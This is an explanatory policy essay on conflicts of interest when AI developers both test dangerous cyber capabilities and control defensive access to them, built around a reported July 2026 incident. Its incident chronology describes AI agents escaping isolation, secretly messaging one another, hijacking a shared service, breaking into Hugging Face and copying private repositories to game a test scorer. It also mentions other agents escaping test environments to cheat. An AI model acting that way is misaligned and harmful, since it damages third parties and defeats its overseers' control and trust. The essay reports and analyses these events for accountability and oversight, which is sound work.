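# Who investigates when an AI developer controls both an offensive capability and defensive access to it

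## The roles one developer holds, and the incident that brought them into conflict

A few companies build AI models that can break into computer systems. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best documented. Each tests how dangerous its own models are, decides which outsiders may use the dangerous abilities, sells them access, and gives the public its own account when a model does harm. These roles came into conflict in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI, which had built the models and set up the test, then investigated the break-in.

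### One skill, two uses

An offensive cyber capability is the ability to enter a computer system, or make it run commands, without its owner's permission. Such attacks often begin with a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the programmer never meant to allow. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to work out how to use it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw exists and that someone can reach it, from an exploit, which uses the flaw to do damage, for instance by running the attacker's code on the machine. Building exploits has taken experts a lot of time, and attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of known vulnerabilities, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a spring 2026 policy analysis from Just Security.

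Defenders need the same skill, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and a security team with a long list of flaws needs to know which ones an attacker could really use. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving defenders access to a powerful model, it argued that the abilities that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it good at finding and fixing flaws. Attack and defense differ in whose system it is and what happens to the flaw afterwards, but a request to a model often reveals neither. A developer therefore cannot remove the offensive ability without also removing the defensive one. It can withhold the ability from general users (a restricted capability) and let some people use it to protect systems (defensive access).

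### Why developers test with safeguards off

Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. These safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores the same as one that cannot write it. A thief who copied the model, or a user who talked it out of refusing, would still have access to its full ability. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident gives this as the reason it runs cyber evaluations without its usual filters. OpenAI uses the results to estimate the most a model can do and to decide what protection the released version needs.

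The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities that vendors have since patched. For each, the model receives the flawed software and a description of the flaw, and must write an exploit that retrieves a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the tasks in the intended way within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The test would not have shown an increase of that size if the models had refused the tasks.

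This is a good argument for switching off refusals and filters, but not for leaving off the monitors OpenAI had built to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI did not run them on these evaluations in July, although a monitor that only alerts a human does not change the score. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had by then tuned its monitors with knowledge of the incident. Still, the company now requires such monitoring for evaluations in which its strongest models use tools, so it evidently believes monitoring is compatible with accurate testing.

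### What a conflict of interest is

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a National Academies committee in 2009, gives the most useful definition of a conflict of interest. The definition comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies. A person or organization has a conflict of interest when its situation makes it more likely that a secondary interest, such as money, will distort its judgment about a primary interest it has a duty to serve. For an AI developer, the primary interest is public safety. The secondary interests include revenue, reputation and a lead over rivals, which can all be legitimate.

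Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone, so pointing one out is a judgment about the situation, not about a person's character. A developer that investigates its own accident has a conflict of interest even if every sentence of its report is true. The committee had practical reasons for defining the term this way. Outsiders can seldom establish motives, especially an institution's, because a large decision consists of many small ones that nobody reviews. People competent to judge the decision itself may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

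People often contrast "actual" conflicts of interest with "perceived" ones, but the National Academies committee thought this did more harm than good because it suggests that no real conflict exists until someone has been corrupted. Once money or ambition has distorted a judgment, the problem is something else, such as misconduct, and it calls for evidence and a different procedure. The appearance of influence is an even weaker basis for a charge of conflict, since uninformed people can find almost anything suspicious. The committee wanted such charges to rest on circumstances that past experience has shown to be risky. OpenAI therefore has a conflict of interest in reporting on the July incident, even though nothing on the public record proves that commercial interest distorted its account.

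Some conflicts are also more serious than others. The committee asked how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. It then asked how much harm could follow, how widely, and who could hold the decision-maker to account. Discretion is a particular concern with a developer, because it makes so many decisions about a model where no outsider can watch. But the committee would allow some conflicts. It would sometimes let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design the early trial, because the inventor may be needed to make the trial safe. Much of the case for developer control likewise holds that the party with the conflict may be needed for safety.

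### The four roles

Evaluation is the developer's earliest role. The developer has the model before anyone else and usually runs the tests. Anthropic ran the ExploitGym trials of Mythos Preview itself. It also ran its own models on a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, but gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's makers, who verified them. Governments can also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be a step up from earlier models, in an evaluation whose text appears in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

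The decision to restrict Mythos Preview followed from the evaluation. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan a general release. Cheng and colleagues name the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons. Anthropic also reported that over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, and it withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. Withholding them was responsible, but it meant that outsiders had to take most of the evidence for the restriction on trust, at least until the patches came.

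Granting or selling access is the third job, and the one that brings in money. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations. Just Security puts the support at $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. OpenAI has a parallel program, Trusted Access for Cyber, through which it vets defenders and gives them access to more of its models' abilities. Free credits are generous, but they are also a common way to win customers. A company that publishes a high score on a hacking test is therefore warning the public and also promoting its model to security buyers.

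Last, the developer answers for incidents, in which a model or someone using it gains unauthorized access to real systems or does other real harm. At least one group obtained Anthropic's Mythos without permission through one of the company's vendors. The Decoder also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as saying that Anthropic, too, had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. In such cases the developer holds the logs, employs the witnesses and understands the model best.

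No one designed this arrangement. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model is well placed to hold the model back, and somebody then has to decide which defenders get access first. The company can do both by itself in days. Just Security calls Glasswing a promising start but objects that it leaves too much to individual companies' judgment. In the spring of 2026, the US Commerce Department had agreements with several developers to test models before release, and the Trump administration reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organizations. These ad hoc interventions dealt with testing and access, and did not settle who would investigate if something went wrong.

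### The July 2026 incident

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and on a research model it never meant to release. Many copies of each model ran at once as agents, programs that pursue a task through a long series of actions on a computer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both limits by exploiting flaws in a shared software service. The chronology below follows OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

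| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in earlier training runs leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission. | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity. | OpenAI's on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of the shared service. It rebuilds the service and resumes testing. | Security responders know of the takeover. Their leaders do not grasp that agents have been communicating. |
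| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems and copy four private code repositories. | Hugging Face detects an intruder that week but cannot say whose. OpenAI is unaware. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly and says it has told law enforcement. | The public learns that an AI agent carried out the attack. Hugging Face does not know which model. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. | OpenAI still does not know that its own models did it. |
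| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, and it begins stopping the ExploitGym runs. | OpenAI sees an internal problem and no link to Hugging Face. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them. | Both companies realize that they are probably investigating the same event. |
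| July 21 | OpenAI acknowledges publicly that its models were responsible. | The public. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, a second nonprofit, publish theirs. | The public gets a detailed account. |

OpenAI learned what its models had done about a week after they did it, which Forlini (2026) lists first among the findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It made the connection only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and the two companies had talked. Yet different people at OpenAI had held parts of the relevant information since May. This looks more like poor coordination than concealment, but that reading depends heavily on OpenAI's own chronology, because the outside investigators did not examine how the company had conducted its inquiry.

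The company's account also shifted as it learned more. In its acknowledgment of July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert of July 19 supports that in a narrow sense, but a reader in July could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself, and the August chronology shows that it had not. The July post also said that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which was limited to dates set by OpenAI and subject to its redactions, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to get the scorer to accept them as honest work.

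OpenAI had labeled its July findings preliminary, and early accounts of complicated break-ins are often wrong. The concern for a conflict of interest is how much latitude the writer of such an account has. OpenAI's choice of words in two documents it published on August 26 is a small example. In the technical report, it wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote "should have", which admits a failure that "could have" does not.

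OpenAI acts in all four roles in its July 21 post. It explains why it tests models with safeguards reduced, reports the harm that followed, announces that it has brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, and encourages other defenders to apply. The access was valuable to Hugging Face, especially because safeguards on commercial models had just blocked its analysis of the attack logs. But it also brought the victim, which held the best evidence outside OpenAI's control, into a program that OpenAI runs. This does not seem to have stopped Hugging Face from speaking publicly. In late July, it published a long technical account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post. Forlini (2026) contrasts the two in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

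By then other AI executives were pressing OpenAI to release more information. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was conducting a thorough review with external advisors, overseen by the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents across the industry, ideally, or at least to review the developer's own investigation. That would move part of the investigating role outside the company and leave the other three roles with the developer. Perhaps they belong there, since no outsider can test a model until its developer provides it, and a company that has measured a danger can withhold the model the same day. That arrangement is harder to defend when the company is investigating its own failure.

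## Listing each decision and what the developer gains or loses by it

The best time to look for a developer's conflicts of interest is before an incident, when nobody yet knows which choices will embarrass it. One way is to list the decisions the developer makes alone and how each option would affect its sales, legal exposure and reputation. The table does this for seven decisions, roughly in the order they arise.

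| Decision | Commercial pull | Legal pull | Reputational pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the model? | A high rating advertises the model's power but delays general sale. | A high rating may bring government controls. A low one may look negligent if harm follows. | Caution earns trust, but repeated alarms start to look like marketing. |
| Who gets access? | Large customers pay the most and may stay. | Admitting a careless user invites claims. | Famous partners lend prestige, and one misuse can undo it. |
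| What counts as an incident? | A narrow definition avoids interrupting tests and releases. | The label may trigger a duty to report. | A narrow definition keeps the count low until an outsider finds a case it left out. |
| Who is told? | Early notice alarms customers. Late notice may drive them away. | Prompt notice limits the damage but gives claimants evidence. | The first to speak gets credit for candor but may have to correct the story. |
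| Who investigates? | Insiders cost less and keep trade secrets. | Lawyers may be able to keep findings confidential. | Respected outsiders make a favorable report believable. |
| What may investigators see? | Limits protect research methods and save staff time. | More access can produce more evidence of fault. | Full access earns credibility and risks embarrassment. |
| What gets published? | Detail reassures some buyers and helps rivals. | Admissions support claims, and so can misleading statements. | Candor helps most when the findings are mild. |

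Many of these incentives oppose each other, so the table can't be used to predict which choice a developer will favor, but an outsider can use it to see where to ask questions. The definition of an incident is easy to overlook because someone can settle it without realizing they are making a decision. OpenAI's on-call staff may have done this on June 27, when they advised that the flagged test run need not stop.

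### When a warning is also an advertisement

Rating a model's danger gives the developer the most complicated incentives, because a warning also promotes the model. Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

If the Mythos announcement was marketing, it ended up hurting Anthropic. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how the announcement helped turn a hands-off administration toward controls. On June 2 an executive order provided for federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards around its riskiest functions. Amazon then told White House officials about a way to bypass those safeguards, and the government barred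 all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic found the rule so hard to comply with that it withdrew both.

A warning also reaches competitors, and Ding models their response mathematically. In the model, a laboratory that finds proof of a hazard decides whether to publish it. If it does, defenders patch their systems, but a rival may also speed up its own research, because dangerous findings come more often from advanced projects and the warning suggests that the laboratory may be ahead. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses the most if rivals speed up, so it has the most reason not to publish. In Ding's illustrative calculation, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with such proof publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others, so the public would hear less often from the developers whose models it most needs to know about.

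The same model contains a defense of voluntary warnings. If a laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will accept the disadvantages of warning only if doing so makes an accident less likely overall, even after the rival responds. Outside rewards, which Ding says include publicity, remove this guarantee, and a large enough reward leads to warnings that raise the risk. So if a developer benefits from announcing a danger, its willingness to do so is weaker evidence that the announcement made anyone safer. This does not show that Anthropic's warning was a mistake. Ding says public records are not enough to establish even whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule.

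### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have argued that sellers will disclose what they know even when no law requires it. Grossman (1981) illustrates this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a box that holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and the seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller stays silent, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and does best to state the true number.

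Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If buyers can tell when something is missing, they assume the worst about it, so the salesman does best by telling them everything. If AI incidents worked this way, a developer could not gain by withholding a report or leaving facts out of it, and reporting laws would add little.

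But the argument requires outsiders to know that there is something to disclose. Milgrom points out that his buyers can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The public cannot verify that statement from an AI developer. OpenAI was silent in the week after the July break-in out of ignorance, but outsiders could not tell this from concealment. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that when buyers cannot tell the two apart, they still think somewhat less of a silent firm, but not as badly as they would if they knew it was hiding something. A firm with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never investigated.

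A developer that has had no incidents cannot prove it as convincingly as a seller can prove that a box is full by opening it. The silent developers therefore include the best as well as the worst, and it would be unreasonable to treat them all as guilty. Staying silent may also be the responsible choice, as it was with the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

People may not be suspicious enough even when suspicion is justified. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were too trusting when information was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of an incident report get very little feedback, since an omitted finding may never come out.

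They also have limited time. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman picks the most favorable ones. The July incident produced more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board alone, so someone had to decide which of them the public would hear about.

The theory is more useful once everyone knows that an incident has happened. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of their work, so readers could see which questions it didn't cover and know to be skeptical about those.

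### A choice between a narrow and a broad investigation

After an incident, a developer has to decide how widely to investigate. The following example uses invented numbers. A narrow investigation covers only the known break-in. A broad one also covers earlier weeks and other models, and it has a 30 percent chance of finding something worse, which the developer would then have to publish at a cost of $200 million in lost sales and legal claims. Whatever it finds, the broad investigation earns the developer credibility worth $40 million. If the narrow investigation counts as zero, the value of the broad one, in millions of dollars, is

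40 − (0.30 × 200) = −20

The developer expects to lose $20 million by investigating broadly, so it chooses the narrow investigation. It would choose the broad one only if the chance of a worse finding were below 20 percent. The developer doesn't count what the public would gain from learning about the worse problem, so even a $1 billion public gain wouldn't change its choice.

The narrow investigation is also risky because someone else may uncover the problem later, through the victim's logs or an employee who talks. If outsiders would discover an existing problem one time in four, at the same $200 million cost to the developer, the narrow investigation has an expected cost of 0.30 × 0.25 × 200, or $15 million. It is still the cheaper option, but only slightly. The table shows what would change the developer's choice.

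| Circumstances (all figures invented) | Narrow, $ million | Broad, $ million | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders never discover the problem | 0 | −20 | Narrow |
| Outsiders discover it one time in four | −15 | −20 | Narrow |
| One time in four, with a $100 million penalty on discovery | −22.5 | −20 | Broad |
| One time in four, with a $10 million forfeit for any narrow investigation | −25 | −20 | Broad |
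| One time in four, but the developer chooses before any incident and expects only a 10 percent chance of a worse finding | −5 | +20 | Broad |

A penalty on discovery would have to exceed about $67 million to change the developer's choice, because the developer would pay it only if the problem exists and an outsider finds it, which has a probability of 7.5 percent. A forfeit for choosing the narrow investigation would have to exceed only $5 million, because the developer would pay it every time. The forfeit works only if outsiders can see how broad the investigation was, which is a good reason to insist on publishing its scope.

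Prior commitment works because the developer decides before an incident, when it knows less. A company that thinks a worse finding is unlikely would gladly promise a broad investigation for the sake of its credibility. After an incident, its engineers may have seen enough to raise their estimate of that likelihood from 10 to 30 percent, and the company will want to withdraw the promise. The promise therefore has to be binding, perhaps through a contract with customers or an insurer that sets the scope of the investigation and the penalty for breaking the promise. It also has to cover publication, because a developer that can delete the worst findings can order a broad investigation, gain the $40 million in credibility and avoid the $200 million cost.

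If credibility were worth more than $60 million to the developer, it would choose the broad investigation without pressure, even when nobody else could discover the problem. OpenAI gave its outside investigators more than it first offered. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them a more complete set of transcripts because they had complained of gaps. A company that valued credibility highly, or had little fear of what the investigators would find, would probably do that. But OpenAI kept the same range of dates in scope, which left out the episodes in May.

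### The case for trusting the developer

The developer understands its system better than anyone else. METR and Redwood's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Mistakes like this are a good reason to have insiders at hand, but the outsiders' ignorance was partly due to the terms of their visits. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller data. They credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders, but object that the company chose who came and what they saw. Investigators need the developer's expertise, but supplying it does not normally entitle a company to choose who investigates.

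The argument from speed is strongest for decisions about access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release models, argues that once AI makes flaws easy to find, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them. Defenders then keep a head start only while they have the newest model and attackers have an older one. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If a committee took three months to decide who should have access, it would use up a third to a half of that lead. A dangerous test has to be stopped immediately, but investigating it is less urgent. OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after it acknowledged the attack, and an outside body could have appointed investigators in that time if it had already existed.

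There is also a real danger of spreading the capability, because anyone who examines a working exploit could leak it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that developers should keep many security details from the public, but point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors and to penetration testers, the specialists they hire to attack their own systems. For the most sensitive material, they suggest giving access to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That would address most of the danger without letting the developer choose the auditors. According to the Stimson Center, restriction also has a political drawback because it concentrates control over AI in a few companies and agencies, though the center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

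Reputation gives developers a reason to be open, and sometimes they are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a report that METR published in May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models and shared a lot of confidential material. METR described 44 cases in which an agent knowingly did something its user did not want. This is more voluntary openness than economic theory would predict. Still, four companies reporting together share the embarrassment, while a company with a serious incident of its own has more to lose by disclosing it, and its reputation suffers only if people find out.

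The threat of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to avoid recording what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, cites evidence from cyber insurance to warn that firms trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that could prove negligence. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms' silence about risks remains a problem when they pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. Under strict liability, where firms pay however careful they were, buyers no longer need information about the risk because they will be compensated anyway. That result assumes the victim knows whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know this at first.

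The most serious objection to outside control is that forced disclosure may leave everyone knowing less. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms that must publish whatever they learn about a risk have less reason to study it, and society can end up worse off than if disclosure were voluntary. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but discourages firms from looking for information. An AI developer might run fewer monitors if it had to report everything they caught.

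Evidence from medical devices suggests this objection is less decisive. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some devices and released 6 million previously withheld reports of harm or malfunction. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, find that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17 percent. Most of the fall came from firms learning about competitors' products, and little came from losing the ability to withhold reports about their own. The devices firms did introduce were more incremental, but safer and of higher quality. The study measured new products, not how hard firms looked for hazards, so it tests the objection only indirectly.

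A regulator can also require developers to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would not reduce investigation if the government could fully control what firms investigate. No regulator knows enough for that, but regulators do make mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance, and they could make AI developers monitor dangerous tests and keep the logs. Some reports could go to defenders in confidence. In Ding's illustrative calculation, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings reduces from 61 to 8 percent the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up, and it leads more laboratories to report what they find.

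A drawback of voluntary openness is that it can influence how investigators write their reports. METR wrote that it was conscious, while investigating, that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It stands by its conclusions, but says this concern affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. An investigator that OpenAI could not turn away would have had much less reason to worry about future invitations.

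## Deciding which defenders get access

A developer that withholds a hacking ability from the public still has to decide which defenders may use it. Those it admits, most of whom pay for access, can repair their software sooner than those it turns away. Anthropic and OpenAI make this decision through three programs. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, while its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber take applications.

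### Who gets in, and on what terms

Anthropic named only the founding partners among the organizations it admitted to Glasswing at launch. These included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to. This is a conflict of interest by the National Academies' definition, although a neutral body would probably have picked the same four because so many people depend on their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the model's price as $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) it reads and $125 per million it writes, with credits to cover members' use during the preview.

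On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible criterion, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied it, because the company did not name the new members.

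Anthropic worked with the US government on the expansion. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that when the export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later that month, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

The Cyber Verification Program is for people whose security work runs into Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

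- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware, responding to attacks and confirming flaws. Individuals and organizations may apply.
- Red Team Access covers authorized break-in tests and exploit development. Only organizations may apply, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government, and Anthropic moves existing Glasswing members into this tier without a new review for current models.

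A security firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability or with a recognized testing accreditation. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted report or client reference. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. They need separate approval before using the model to serve customers.

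OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. Individuals and organizations can apply for Daybreak Blue, but only organizations can apply for Daybreak Red, which includes models trained for security work. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires an additional approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of customers. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last criterion gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, since almost any large customer would meet it, though the company states that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access.

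Which tier defenders are given can matter more than whether they are admitted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95 percent of requests for advanced work such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 percent with Blue access and 1.5 percent without it. Blue access therefore offered little more than public access for that kind of work, although it did remove filters that block more routine defense.

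| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anthropic selects organizations | Individuals for the lowest tier, organizations for all three | Individuals for Blue, organizations for Blue and Red |
| Main criteria | Harm an attack on the member's code could do | Identity, type of work, security controls, proof of skill | Identity, risk, intended use, benefit to wider security |
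| Price | Token prices, with $100 million in credits | A paid plan or account, plus any usage charges | Standard prices, with $1 billion in subsidies and discounts for US governments |
| Main conditions | Defensive work on the member's own and open-source software | Data retention, no customer services without approval | Authorized systems only, internal use, monitoring |
| Members | About 200 by June 2026 | Anthropic gives no figure | 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September 2026 |
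| After a refusal | No appeal in the published terms | Reapply after seven days | Retry if OpenAI offers it; support staff cannot override a failed verification |
| US government role | Worked with Anthropic on the June expansion | Helps review the top tier | Every verified government body qualifies for Blue |

OpenAI has been the more generous of the two in admitting people, a contrast Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) drew as early as April. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August defenders were still complaining that the leading models often refused their requests. OpenAI has also done more to help defenders who can't pay. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, mainly for water and electricity operators, local governments,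 small banks and similar organizations. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) promised every verified US government body Blue access at half price.

Like Anthropic's credits, the subsidy may also win OpenAI customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. A water utility that rebuilds its security routine around the free model will find it hard to switch when the credit runs out. The utility may still be much safer than before, and few other companies were offering to help.

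Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply with better evidence but describes no appeal against a program decision, although its *Identity verification* mentions appeals over identity checks. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw a member's access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI does not let its support staff overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. It also removed some individuals' access after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologized, then required them to reapply under its current rules with no guarantee of regaining access.

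In October Anthropic published some general reasons why it might refuse an organization. These included the laws the organization operates under, the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A later version of the page, updated to cover Claude Mythos 5.2, omits the list. OpenAI's members include defense and law enforcement organizations. A contractor that builds tools for the police might therefore be accepted by one company and refused by the other, without learning the real reason from either.

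### What access did for Glasswing firms

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether a restricted release helps defenders. It covers 176,384 vulnerabilities published from January 2024 to October 2026 in the international CVE system, which gives each one a standard identifier, plus 720 that appear only in a Chinese database. Mosk linked each vulnerability to the firms whose products it affects, the people credited with finding it (where known), and records of attacks that used it.

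The study follows 13 Glasswing firms: the 12 launch partners (including Anthropic) plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred throughout. A second group is 26 large firms from elsewhere that were not members at launch. Some may have joined in the June expansion, so Mosk ends that comparison in May. Both comparisons measure how each group changed after the launch, so it doesn't matter that Microsoft always publishes far more vulnerabilities than a Chinese router maker. The result would be wrong if something other than Mythos Preview had changed one group's disclosures in the same months.

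From April to September, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms'. Each Glasswing firm had averaged 29 a month before the launch, so this was about 36 more a month. High-impact vulnerabilities rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the firms weren't padding the count with trivial flaws. The sharpest increase was in vulnerabilities found by internal teams, with the average firm going from publishing about 4 of these a month to 32.

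Mosk found no effect when testing a pretend launch a year earlier, and leaving out any one firm didn't change the conclusion. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms alone, however, the estimated increase was only about 40 percent, and less certain. That estimate covers just the first two months of access, before the largest increases, so it isn't directly comparable with the finding that disclosures doubled. But the doubling depends mostly on the comparison with Chinese firms, and Chinese law restricts what researchers may publish. Mosk found no sign that China had changed its rules or practice around the launch.

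Some outside researchers seem to have moved away from software whose owners now had a powerful tool that competed with them. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found vulnerabilities in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer vulnerabilities in it than they would have if they had followed the pattern of researchers with no such history. They found about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were no more likely to stop working.

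Yet total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, and most of the increase came from newcomers with no credited reports in 2024. The 57 percent decline is also small in absolute terms, at about one fewer report every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code. Some of the decline may have started before the launch. So Glasswing didn't drive outsiders away from these firms' software, though it may have made bug hunting there less rewarding for some of the people who had done it longest.

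Attackers did not appear to benefit from the extra disclosures. The share of Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers used within a month was 1.4 percent before the launch and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the number they used did not change detectably, staying at about 6.5 a month over a three-month window. If a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two, then publishes another 100 that attackers never use, the share halves but the number used stays at two. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution and treats even the fall as suggestive. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

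It may be too early to see the benefit. Before the launch, attackers had probably already found many of the flaws they used that summer, so removing undiscovered ones would reduce attacks only later. Mosk also can't see whether users installed the patches, how many flaws remain, or how many the firms had found but not published. The study measures the advantage of Mythos Preview over the AI tools that other firms had, so it doesn't measure the value of AI as a whole. It can't show whether Anthropic admitted the right organizations either. A hospital software company with three security staff might have gained more from access than Google did, or it might have had nobody free to deal with the flaws the model found.

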